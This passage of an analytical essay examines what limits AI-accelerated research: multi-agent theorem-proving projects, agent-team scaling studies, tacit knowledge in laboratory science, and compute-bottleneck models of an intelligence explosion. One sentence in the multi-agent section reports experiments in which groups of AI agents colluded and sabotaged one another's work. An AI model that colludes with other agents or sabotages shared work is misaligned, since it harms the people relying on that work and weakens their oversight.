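Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job, but a million researchers who can't finish one project any sooner can start a thousand others. The law therefore limits how soon one result arrives more than how many results arrive each year. A whole field can still have sequential steps if each project needs findings from the one before. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which asks when a crash programme could build AGI, argues that money speeds up research most when there are several approaches to try at once. A programme that depends on one speculative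 advance after another is much harder to speed up.

### Two very large proofs

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995. Dozens of agents translated a simplified version of his argument into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Over 11 days they wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. A researcher occasionally told them what to do next.

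In several failed early attempts, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. A coordination platform called Prove2Me rescued the project. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind it, describes its main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and others could look up which pieces still needed work. Plain-language descriptions of each theorem helped agents find and reuse what others had proved. Prove2Me is a very clear example of Trammell's parallelization technology.

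Anthropic later repeated the proof with a thousand agents, one leading and 999 helping, as Martin (2026) describes in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. The agents had only ordinary programming tools and a shared database where they claimed tasks and left notes. They worked without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them. They finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the original run, and produced a third as much output and a proof one-seventh as long.

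We can't tell the effect of team size from this comparison, because the thousand agents ran on a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 proved lemmas from the earlier work, so they didn't have to do all the dividing themselves. The run does show that ordinary hardware can limit the number of agents. When Anthropic put all the agents on one machine, it reached its limit at about a hundred, and more than half of the hundred-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Running the agents on separate machines removed that limit.

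Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, set out to formalize a longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and about a hundred mathematicians proved it across roughly 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

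Both projects divided well for the same reasons. The goal was fixed, and people had already found a route to it. Axiom's agents began with a plan of 108 milestones taken from 139 papers and books, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues show in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Lean checked every piece, so one agent could use another's theorem without reading its proof or trusting its author. Any valid proof of a statement would do, whatever its style.

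Precise statements also remove much of the waiting. An agent can prove that A follows from B and C while others are still working on B and C. Han Yangmei (2026) reported in China Science Daily that a smaller project on the same classification contained 30,298 definitions and theorems, and that its longest chain of dependent results was 458 steps. If each took equally long and had to wait for the ones it depended on, then however many agents there were, they could have worked at most about 66 times as fast as one. Agents that can rely on a statement before anyone has proved it don't face that limit.

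The project's own team measured much smaller gains. In *FormaTheoria*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that working in parallel on selected proofs was 4.2 times as fast as working sequentially. Combining the pieces was hard because the source papers sometimes gave different objects the same name or defined the same object in different ways, so two correct translations could be incompatible. Han reports that the system made changes one at a time when they might affect the whole project.

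In open research, B and C are guesses, and if C turns out to be false, everyone who built on it may have to start again. Axiom met a mild form of this problem. Its proof had to depart noticeably from the published one in 34 places, including one where its team had to replace a faulty argument. Proving a theorem for the first time is a harder test.

### What happens as teams grow

Large showcase projects rarely have a control group. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google and academic researchers, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. In the first kind, a lead agent assigned the work. In the second, the agents debated as equals. The third combined these two approaches, and in the fourth the agents worked in isolation and their answers were simply joined. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task and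 team design. The table gives each benchmark's best and worst team result relative to a single agent.

| Task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a crafting game | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. In the crafting game, a single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and make the object in three turns. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though every agent could already see the inventory, and then spent its effort on messages about the two.

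The number of turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7, so doubling the team more than tripled the turns. Kim and colleagues concluded that beyond three or four agents, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning. They also found that using a team tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Of their results, this one held up best in their statistical checks.

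These findings show the effect of splitting a fixed amount of thinking among agents, because every team had the same total budget as the single agent. A developer with spare computers can add agents without reducing the budgets of the others. The budgets in the study were also small, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, while the Fermat project used about six billion, more than a million times as many. Kim and colleagues used models from 2025 and earlier, and tested teams of at most nine agents.

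*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Trammell's question by comparing agents that shared notes and files in a common folder with the same number of agents working alone, counting only the best result from the independent group. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, a communicating team succeeded as often as an independent group four times its size. The advantage grew with the number of agents. Teams reliably solved some tasks that no single agent could, because once one agent made a breakthrough, the others could start from it. Even so, the largest team, with 33 agents running a mid-sized model, solved only 8% of the tasks.

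Teams also did well on two small research problems. One was to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with high accuracy. Four communicating agents got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best agent working alone and 2,461 for the best known human solution. But when agents had little computing power or no clear measure of progress, independent work could be better. Many research questions lack a measure of progress as clear as a program's size in bytes.

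*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. Whether the work could be divided mattered more than the number of agents. They divided it easily while they had hundreds of separate tests to pass. But compiling the Linux operating system was one huge test, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini got them to work in parallel again by having an existing compiler handle most of the files, so that each agent could look for errors in different ones. The agents eventually wrote 100,000 lines of code for about $20,000.

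Tools for coordination are improving. The software company Cursor had old and new versions of its agent teams build a database program from scratch. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost. Cursor sells such tools, and the result concerns cost rather than the largest useful team, but applying Trammell's model would require measuring this kind of improvement.

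Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) explains that agents work together efficiently when each can treat the others as tools, sending a defined request and getting back a defined result. They still struggle when they must deal with one another as long-lived equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. In Anthropic's experiments, groups of agents failed to coordinate, colluded and sabotaged one another's work. A scientific field consists largely of long-lived equals with their own goals, so success with a lead agent and 999 helpers may not carry over to it.

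### Evans and Holme on AI collectives

James Evans, who co-authored the study of large and small teams, and colleagues argued for AI collectives in a 2026 essay in *Science*. The network scientist Petter Holme replied in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He summarises their argument as saying that people together can solve problems that no individual can, so AI agents that interact socially should be able to do the same.

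Holme finds this argument unconvincing. Groups can make their members stupider as well as smarter, and he suggests that the two effects may now roughly cancel. If so, collective intelligence has taken human knowledge about as far as it can, and AI agents trained on that knowledge would reach the same limit. He thinks nobody knows which account is right, and would like researchers to find out before going further.

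Holme's evidence for the wall is weak. He mentions falling returns in academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale, but those returns could fall because the remaining problems are harder, even if scientists work together as well as ever. He has a better objection to arguments from human society, which depend on AI agents continuing to behave like people. He points out that commercial pressure could soon change how they behave. That objection applies equally to Brooks's law and the record of human teams, but it wouldn't apply to Trammell's NanoGPT experiment, which would measure AI agents directly.

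## Knowledge that is not written down

The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem could use one another's results because the Lean files contained everything they needed. A chemist's notes on a difficult reaction contain much less of what a reader needs, so someone who follows them exactly may still fail.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called the missing part tacit knowledge. His slogan was "we can know more than we can tell", which the philosopher Tim Thornton discusses in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*. Most people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others but can't explain how they do it.

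In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe but haven't. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, because it depends on social judgements that change with the situation. Cycling through city traffic takes some of it, since driving customs differ from place to place. Collins thought relational knowledge was the easiest to write down and collective knowledge the hardest.

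Critics dispute both ends of this scheme. Collins counts cycling as a little less tacit because Polanyi gave a formula relating how sharply to turn to the rider's speed and lean, and a robot with fast enough reactions might ride by it. Thornton objects that a robot's success has no bearing on how a human rider knows what to do. He is right about human riders, but a forecast about AI depends on whether a machine can do the task at all, even by a method no human could use. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) disputes the third kind, on the grounds that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn by interacting. If so, AI systems might acquire such knowledge the same way.

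### The laser that nobody built from papers

In the late 1960s many laboratories tried to make gas lasers more powerful by raising the pressure of the gas. At high pressure, the electric discharge that powers the laser tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this problem in 1968 by firing very short pulses across the laser instead of along it. It kept the design secret for two years and announced it early in 1970 as the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

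Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the design of the TEA laser reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and he later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. Several people he spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, but none had succeeded. Each successful laboratory had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

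Secrecy explains part of this. Scientists used the early articles mostly to claim that they had been first, and rival laboratories answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing else. One scientist said he always told the truth, "but not the whole truth".

The builders also didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be extremely accurate. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations found it impossible. Another British laboratory had filed the shape roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that a conversation between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

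In a later account, Collins added that some scientists had copied a short electrical lead from existing lasers without realising that its length was important. Thornton doubts that this counts as knowledge, since nobody knew it. The distinction matters for AI because a system needs access to the expert if an expert has the knowledge, but needs a laser to experiment on if nobody has it.

Collins acknowledged that he had picked a case well suited to his argument, a new experimental field in which few people had yet learned the craft. He also didn't claim that it was impossible to build from a published description. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American laboratory set out to follow it. Its staff first telephoned the authors to check the measurements, then decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

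### Sapphire and pork fat

The second case is the measurement of sapphire's quality factor, or Q. The more slowly a crystal's vibrations die away, the higher its Q. Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University led by Vladimir Braginsky had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian results.

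*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) follows a group at Glasgow University that was trying to repeat earlier measurements of sapphire's Q, which is higher the more slowly a crystal's vibrations decay. The experimenter hangs a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, makes it vibrate with an electric field and uses a laser to time the decay. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the Q look too low.

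1. In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. A Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q.
2. Over three weeks, the Glasgow group tried 20 ways of hanging a crystal that Checkhov had left with them, and never got above about 20 million. When they told him, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said.
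3. Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal. After a week in which they spent 90 hours in the laboratory, they measured a Q of more than 100 million.
4. A member of the Glasgow group who had been there for his visits then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that can pass between scientists who work side by side. Most of the Glasgow examples fit more than one.

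| Kind | Why it isn't in the paper | Example from Glasgow |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The writer keeps it back or has no space for it | Trial runs need only a rough vacuum, which halves the pumping time |
| Mismatched salience | Writer and reader pay attention to different things | A very short thread wastes fewer runs |
| Ostensive | People can show it but not describe it | How much grease to use and how finely to adjust the clamp |
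| Unrecognised | The expert doesn't know that it matters | Parts of the choice and preparation of the thread |
| Uncognizable | Nobody knows how they do it, as with speaking grammatically | None, because both groups shared the same scientific language |

The grease reduced friction between the thread and the crystal. Checkhov used lard, or greased a fine silk thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Some people's skin grease worked well and others' didn't work at all, so the Glasgow notebooks recorded whose grease was on each thread.

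Some of this was already in print. A 1985 book by the Moscow group mentions pork fat and has a diagram of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily mistake the diagram for a rough sketch. An AI system trained on that book would have had both facts but little indication of how much they mattered. The leader of the group that learned from Checkhov said the main thing they learned was patience. Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days before he accepted a low reading, while they would have stopped after a morning.

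Personal contact also gave the Glasgow group a reason to persist. After watching Checkhov work, they trusted him enough to keep trying through months of failure. Contact wasn't strictly necessary, since an Australian group briefly reported its own high values in July 1999, but this came two decades after the Russian results. As a simple improvement, Collins suggested that papers state how many attempts a result took at first and how many it takes now. AI researchers could do this easily because software can record every run, including the failures.

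### What a population knows

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich applies a similar idea to whole societies. In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue that innovations come from people learning from one another across their social networks rather than from a talented few. They call such a network a collective brain. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* names three things that affect how well it works: how people are connected, how accurately they copy one another and how varied their ideas and practices are.

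Henrich had earlier built a model of how a population gains or loses a skill. In its simplest version, every learner copies the most skilled of N people:

change in average skill per generation = −α + β(0.58 + ln N)

Most copies are worse than the original. α is the average loss, and β measures how much the copies vary. In a large population, a few learners will by luck become better than the person they copied, and the next generation can copy them. If α is seven times β, skill grows only when the population, N, is above about 600. If the skill is harder to copy and α is nine times β, N has to be above roughly 4,500.

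Exact digital copying sets both α and β to zero, so the change in skill is zero for any N. A population of AI copies would never lose a skill through bad copying, but it would also get none of the lucky improvements, so all of its progress would have to come from deliberate work.

Henrich designed the model to explain Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. He argued that the islanders had too few people to learn from and gradually lost difficult skills, probably including how to make nets, barbed spears, boomerangs and cold-weather clothing. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, replied that bone points are the only tools the Tasmanians are known to have given up. Bone points were easy to make, and the Tasmanians kept making harder things, such as seaworthy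 bark canoes. The paper also identified eight studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation, such as the riskiness of the environment. Only two of the eight supported a link between population size and complex technology.

In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answered that most of those studies had counted the wrong population. The model concerns everyone who shares information, which can be far more people than one group's census includes. They also showed that the population threshold stays the same if people learn mostly from their parents, as long as they sometimes copy the best. They left Tasmania for a separate paper. Their point about information-sharing is reasonable, but nobody recorded who learned from whom in historical societies, so the theory is hard to test on them and Tasmania is weak evidence for either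 side.

Experiments avoid that problem. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a 2013 experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students drew arrowheads or fishing nets in a computer game over 15 rounds, and the larger groups developed more effective designs.

But more contact isn't always better. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016), groups of six people played a game in which they mixed ingredients to make a virtual medicine. Two separate lines of discoveries led to better ingredients, and the best medicines needed both. In some groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after every trial. The other groups were split into three pairs that worked apart, with one person occasionally visiting another pair.

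The fully connected groups did better at first. But people quickly copied whoever was ahead, so the whole group followed one line, and none completed both lines. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups completed both, and all seven went on to combine them. The result depends on the task. In an earlier experiment where players could jump to any solution at any time, well-connected groups did better. Where discoveries build on earlier ones, a developer that immediately pools everything its AI researchers learn may make faster progress at first but less later.

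### Learning by doing

People also gain knowledge simply by making things. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time total production doubled. As an equation,

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first × n^(−b)

where a 20% fall per doubling means that b is 0.32. The thousandth aeroplane then costs 11% as much as the first. Halving the cost again takes about 7,600 more aeroplanes, so each further improvement needs a much larger amount of production. The equation probably credits too much to experience, because costs also fall when engineers redesign the product or the factory buys parts in bulk.

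Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that much economic growth comes from outside formal research, and that AI would therefore add more to growth by automating ordinary work across the economy than by automating research. If they are right, the ideas production function overstates how much researchers contribute to progress, because some of it comes from factories and offices.

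In the earlier example, a thousandfold rise in research effort produced 133 years of progress in a decade. If half of today's growth in technology comes from sources that extra research doesn't speed up, the decade would instead produce about 113 years of progress. The loss is small because rising difficulty had already offset most of the extra effort. But this calculation assumes that the two kinds of progress simply add together. If a new design is worth little until a factory has learned to make it, slow learning in the factory also limits the progress that comes from research.

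### Missing data and the paradigm tax

An AI system learns mainly from what people have recorded, so it misses much of the knowledge described above. It also has poor sample efficiency, meaning it needs far more examples than a person does. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's cars needed many orders of magnitude more practice.

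In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, September 2026), Tom Davidson asks whether these weaknesses could prevent a software intelligence explosion. He thinks they could significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place. There is plenty of data on coding but much less on skills such as research taste, and developers may have to create training material for most parts of the work.

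Once AI can do the research, he expects it to face what he calls a paradigm tax. Today's models understand the transformer because they trained on millions of tutorials, discussions and programs involving it. The original paper alone would not have been enough. When AI invents a replacement, there won't be similar human writing about it. AI systems could therefore match people at using today's methods, use that ability to invent new ones, and then be worse than people at using the new methods.

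Developers can make up for a lack of human-written examples by having AI write many varied ones, or by finding training methods that need fewer. Both take work that developers don't have to do today, and models often learn less well from AI-written material than from human material.

Davidson also expects better data to become harder to produce. Companies now improve their data largely by drawing on skills that people already have. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Once AI is better than the best experts, it will have to create examples better than any that exist. He thinks this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer are usually easier than solving it. A system can also produce a better demonstration by thinking for longer.

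Davidson expects a delay rather than a halt because each new generation of methods would face about the same handicap. Suppose the first step takes 12 months and each later step takes three quarters as long as the one before. The first four steps take 33 months. If missing data makes every step 50% longer, those four steps take 49 months, but each is still shorter than the last. He would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

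That argument works only if the handicap stays roughly constant. In this example, if it grew by more than a third at every step, the steps would stop getting shorter. It might grow if each new method is further from anything in the human record. Davidson expects it to shrink, because AI systems that learn efficiently would eventually need only a short description of a new method, as people do. But Collins's physicists had good descriptions and still couldn't build the laser. AI software is an easier case, because researchers can copy a working program exactly and run it, which nobody could do with the laser.

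After the explosion, AI would have to learn the rest of the world's jobs. Davidson argues that a good learning method carries over to new subjects even when a trained model doesn't. AlphaZero's method can train a network to master either chess or Go, although a network trained on one can't play the other. If a thousand people in the same job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year.

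Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, is much more doubtful. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, the first round of data wouldn't be good enough, and developers would need time to learn how to use it. He expects many such small delays to stretch the process by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, said that a shortage of experts limits his work and that recordings of people doing their jobs are too unstructured for current methods. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point to self-driving cars, which have taken decades to develop because safety limits how fast developers can experiment on real roads.

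Current practice supports the sceptics but can't settle the matter, because Davidson's argument is about learning methods that nobody has yet invented. The sapphire case offers a little evidence. A camera in Moscow would have captured the lard, the short thread and the long days of small adjustments. It would have been less use in Glasgow, where Checkhov looked at other people's apparatus, suggested changes and saw what happened. To learn that part of the work, an AI system would need to work with the equipment, and would then face the laboratory's delays.

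### Copying a skill

Slow learning matters less for AI than it would for people, because every copy can start with what the original learned.

An experiment in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how much unwritten knowledge helps. Students played a computer game in which they invented tools to build totem poles. Some played four 25-minute sessions on different days and started each with their own record of discoveries. Others played one session each in a chain of four people and started with the previous player's record. Both kinds of record listed the recipe for every tool discovered, but players had to make the tools again.

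By the fourth session, returning players with their own records needed 3.2 minutes to remake everything. People who had inherited a stranger's record needed 8.7 minutes, although they had fewer tools to make. Those 8.7 minutes were 35% of the session, up from 20% for the second person in the chain. The returning players had practice and could remember which combinations had failed, neither of which was in the records. They also ended with much higher scores.

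A copy of an experienced AI system is like the returning player, because it starts with the skill as well as the record. An AI system that only reads another's notes is closer to the next person in the chain. Which comparison applies depends on where the system keeps what it has learned. Today's models do much of their learning on the job in context, which means they use the information in front of them during a task while the underlying model stays the same. According to Forethought, this already takes far fewer examples than training does, but it still has serious weaknesses. A system can pass on what it learns this way only if it hands over its notes or its developer trains the lesson into the model.

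Commercial agreements also limit how widely this knowledge can spread. AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data, so a developer that keeps this promise can't pass what its system learns inside one firm to all the others. Davidson expects firms to sell their data eventually or to have private versions trained for their own use. A private version would protect the firm's secrets but also keep the skill inside that firm.

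Copying helps most with skills that many copies will use. If an AI system needed 10,000 times as much practice as a person to learn to drive, it would need 200,000 hours, as much as 10,000 learner drivers combined. That is far less than it would take to teach a driver for each of millions of cars. But only a handful of laboratories in the world wanted to measure the Q of sapphire, and at that ratio it would be much quicker to teach the people. Skills at the edge of research often have few users and are soon replaced by better methods. For such skills, copying can't make up for slow learning, and AI would need to learn from about as few examples as a person does.

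Some of what an expert knows is also specific to one place. Glasgow's apparatus was different from Moscow's, and even a perfect copy of Checkhov in Glasgow would still have had to find out whose skin had the right grease.

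## Experiments, equipment and time

To measure the Q of sapphire, the Glasgow group needed a crystal, a vacuum chamber and weeks at the bench as well as skill. The ideas production function combines all of these in S, the research effort. Bloom and colleagues calculated S from total research spending, so some of its growth came from buying equipment rather than hiring people. If millions of AI researchers arrived suddenly, the amount of thinking would jump while the equipment stayed the same.

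### Thinking and everything else

Economists often combine different kinds of input with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. With equal weights on two inputs, it is

S = (½C^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

C is cognitive work, and K is everything else research needs, such as instruments, materials and computing power for experiments. S is now the effective research effort that C and K produce together. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other.

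Set C, K and S to 1 today, then raise thinking a thousandfold and keep everything else fixed:

- If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1. S becomes 1/(0.0005 + 0.5), or about 2.
- If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5. S becomes (0.5 × √1000 + 0.5)², or about 266.

The next table adds other values of σ. Its last column uses the new S to recalculate the earlier example, in which a thousandfold rise in S itself produced 133 years of progress in a decade.

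| σ | Research effort after a thousandfold rise in thinking | Limit with unlimited thinking | Years of progress in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 14 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times | 22 |
| 0.9 | 17 times | 512 times | 41 |
| 1 | 32 times | none | 54 |
| 2 | 266 times | none | 101 |

Whether σ is above or below 1 determines whether there is a ceiling. Below 1, the scarcer input limits the result, and no amount of thinking can make up for missing experiments. Changing the weights moves the ceiling but can't remove it. For example, if σ is 0.5, cutting the weight of everything else to one tenth raises the ceiling from 2 to 10. The years of progress in the table are too low for a real decade, because people would keep building laboratories. But they show how a very large AI workforce could achieve little more than today's researchers do if σ is low.

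### Computing power for AI experiments

Besides thinking, the main input to AI research is computing power for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out when a software intelligence explosion is possible with a fixed stock of computers. If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1, but if σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight on thinking has to exceed 1. This is why r fell to a third of its value in Ho and Whitfill's case, where thinking had a weight of one third.

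If σ is below 1, an explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as software improves (β is negative). Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

They estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to staff, and a company that can easily substitute one for the other will respond by buying far more computing power per employee. Formally, σ is the percentage by which the ratio of computing power to staff rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. The data consisted of 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024.

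The simplest version of the model gave a σ of 2.58, so thinking could easily replace computing power. The other version assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. It gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking adds nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

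The two versions give different results because they use different prices for computing. One uses the price of a unit of computing power, which fell. The other uses the cost of one near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest training runs grew so quickly. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If computing was getting cheaper, this suggests that it was replacing researchers, but if it was getting more expensive, this suggests that companies couldn't do without it.

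We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't have yearly figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong. The higher estimate is also sensitive to their assumptions, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently. They describe their checks as giving similar results, but a σ of 0.89, unlike 2.58, is below 1 and therefore implies a ceiling, although a high one.

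A few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson had argued that σ in AI research is probably close to 1. He was answering critics at Epoch AI, who had pointed to estimates from other industries, such as a σ of about 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. If σ were that low in AI research and the two inputs had equal weights, even unlimited numbers of perfect researchers could make AI software improve only five or six times as fast as today.

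Davidson finds a limit below ten implausible because researchers could do so much with more thinking. They could stop unpromising experiments early, make every part of the software more efficient and test ideas on a smaller scale. A washing-machine factory has no close equivalent to these options. The factory estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be about six times as fast if everyone in a company were as good as its best researcher.

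Davidson's most important reply is that research needs experiments, and computing power is only a means to run them. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A critic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and better software doesn't increase the number of those. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the world can run far fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago. That decline should have slowed progress if they were essential.

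That is good evidence against a σ near zero. But total computing power grew enormously over the same decade, which may have kept progress going, so we can't infer from the record what would happen if computing power stopped growing.

The disagreement then depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test a thousandth the size of the largest run is good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu show, however, that a fixed advantage doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To change it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that they could learn about each new generation of models from tests that are smaller relative to the largest run.

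Davidson puts σ most likely between 0.83 and 1. Within that range, the exact value matters much more as the amount of thinking grows. A thousandfold rise in thinking speeds up progress 10 times at the bottom of the range and 32 times at the top, while a hundred-thousandfold rise speeds it up 20 times and 316 times. He estimated a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year. He acknowledges that these are his own judgements about research that nobody has yet seen.

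The time each experiment takes can also limit progress. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that models of an intelligence explosion have neglected the generation time, which is how long it takes for better AI to improve AI research and for that research to produce better AI again. If each new model needs three months of training before it can help build the next, there can be only 40 generations in ten years. Growth could still be faster than exponential, with each generation improving on the last by a larger percentage than the one before, but it couldn't become infinite within the decade.

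### Returns to intelligence in the laboratory

In economics, the marginal return to an input is how much a little more of it adds when the others stay fixed. Extra pilots, for example, add nothing to an air force that has run out of planes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, proposed thinking about intelligence in the same way in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

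Under the formula, this return can fall sharply. If σ is 0.5, doubling today's amount of thinking raises research effort by a third, but doubling it after it has already grown a thousandfold raises research effort by only 0.05%.

Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI copies, each smarter than a Nobel laureate and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He named five things that would limit them:

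- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Some questions lack data. Particle physicists already have many good theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, ethics and people's habits restrict what researchers can do, especially to human patients.
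- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

He nevertheless expected very fast progress in biology. He argued that more than half of biological progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as genome sequencing or a new kind of microscope. He thought that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. AI for Less Suffering quotes his estimate that this would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

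His best evidence is that some of these tools could have arrived much earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The same few people also tend to make several major discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than access to long experiments.

CRISPR is a strong example because the missing step was an idea. But Amodei chose his examples from successes, and we don't know how many equally good ideas depend on an instrument or a measurement that doesn't exist yet. His argument also depends on new tools spreading quickly. Better microscopes speed up biology only after somebody has manufactured thousands of them and biologists have used them in their own experiments.

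### More ideas than tests

Surveys give some idea of what happens when AI increases the supply of thinking in today's laboratories. Codreanu and colleagues, who work at Google, MIT and elsewhere, surveyed scientists and analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. The scientists, who worked in the US and UK according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), reported that using AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. In a 40-hour week, this means doing the same work in about 33 hours, which leaves time for roughly a fifth more.

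About 44% of the scientists surveyed said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, over the previous two years. Forty-one percent had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists were recruited through online panels, so the sample may contain too many frequent users of AI.

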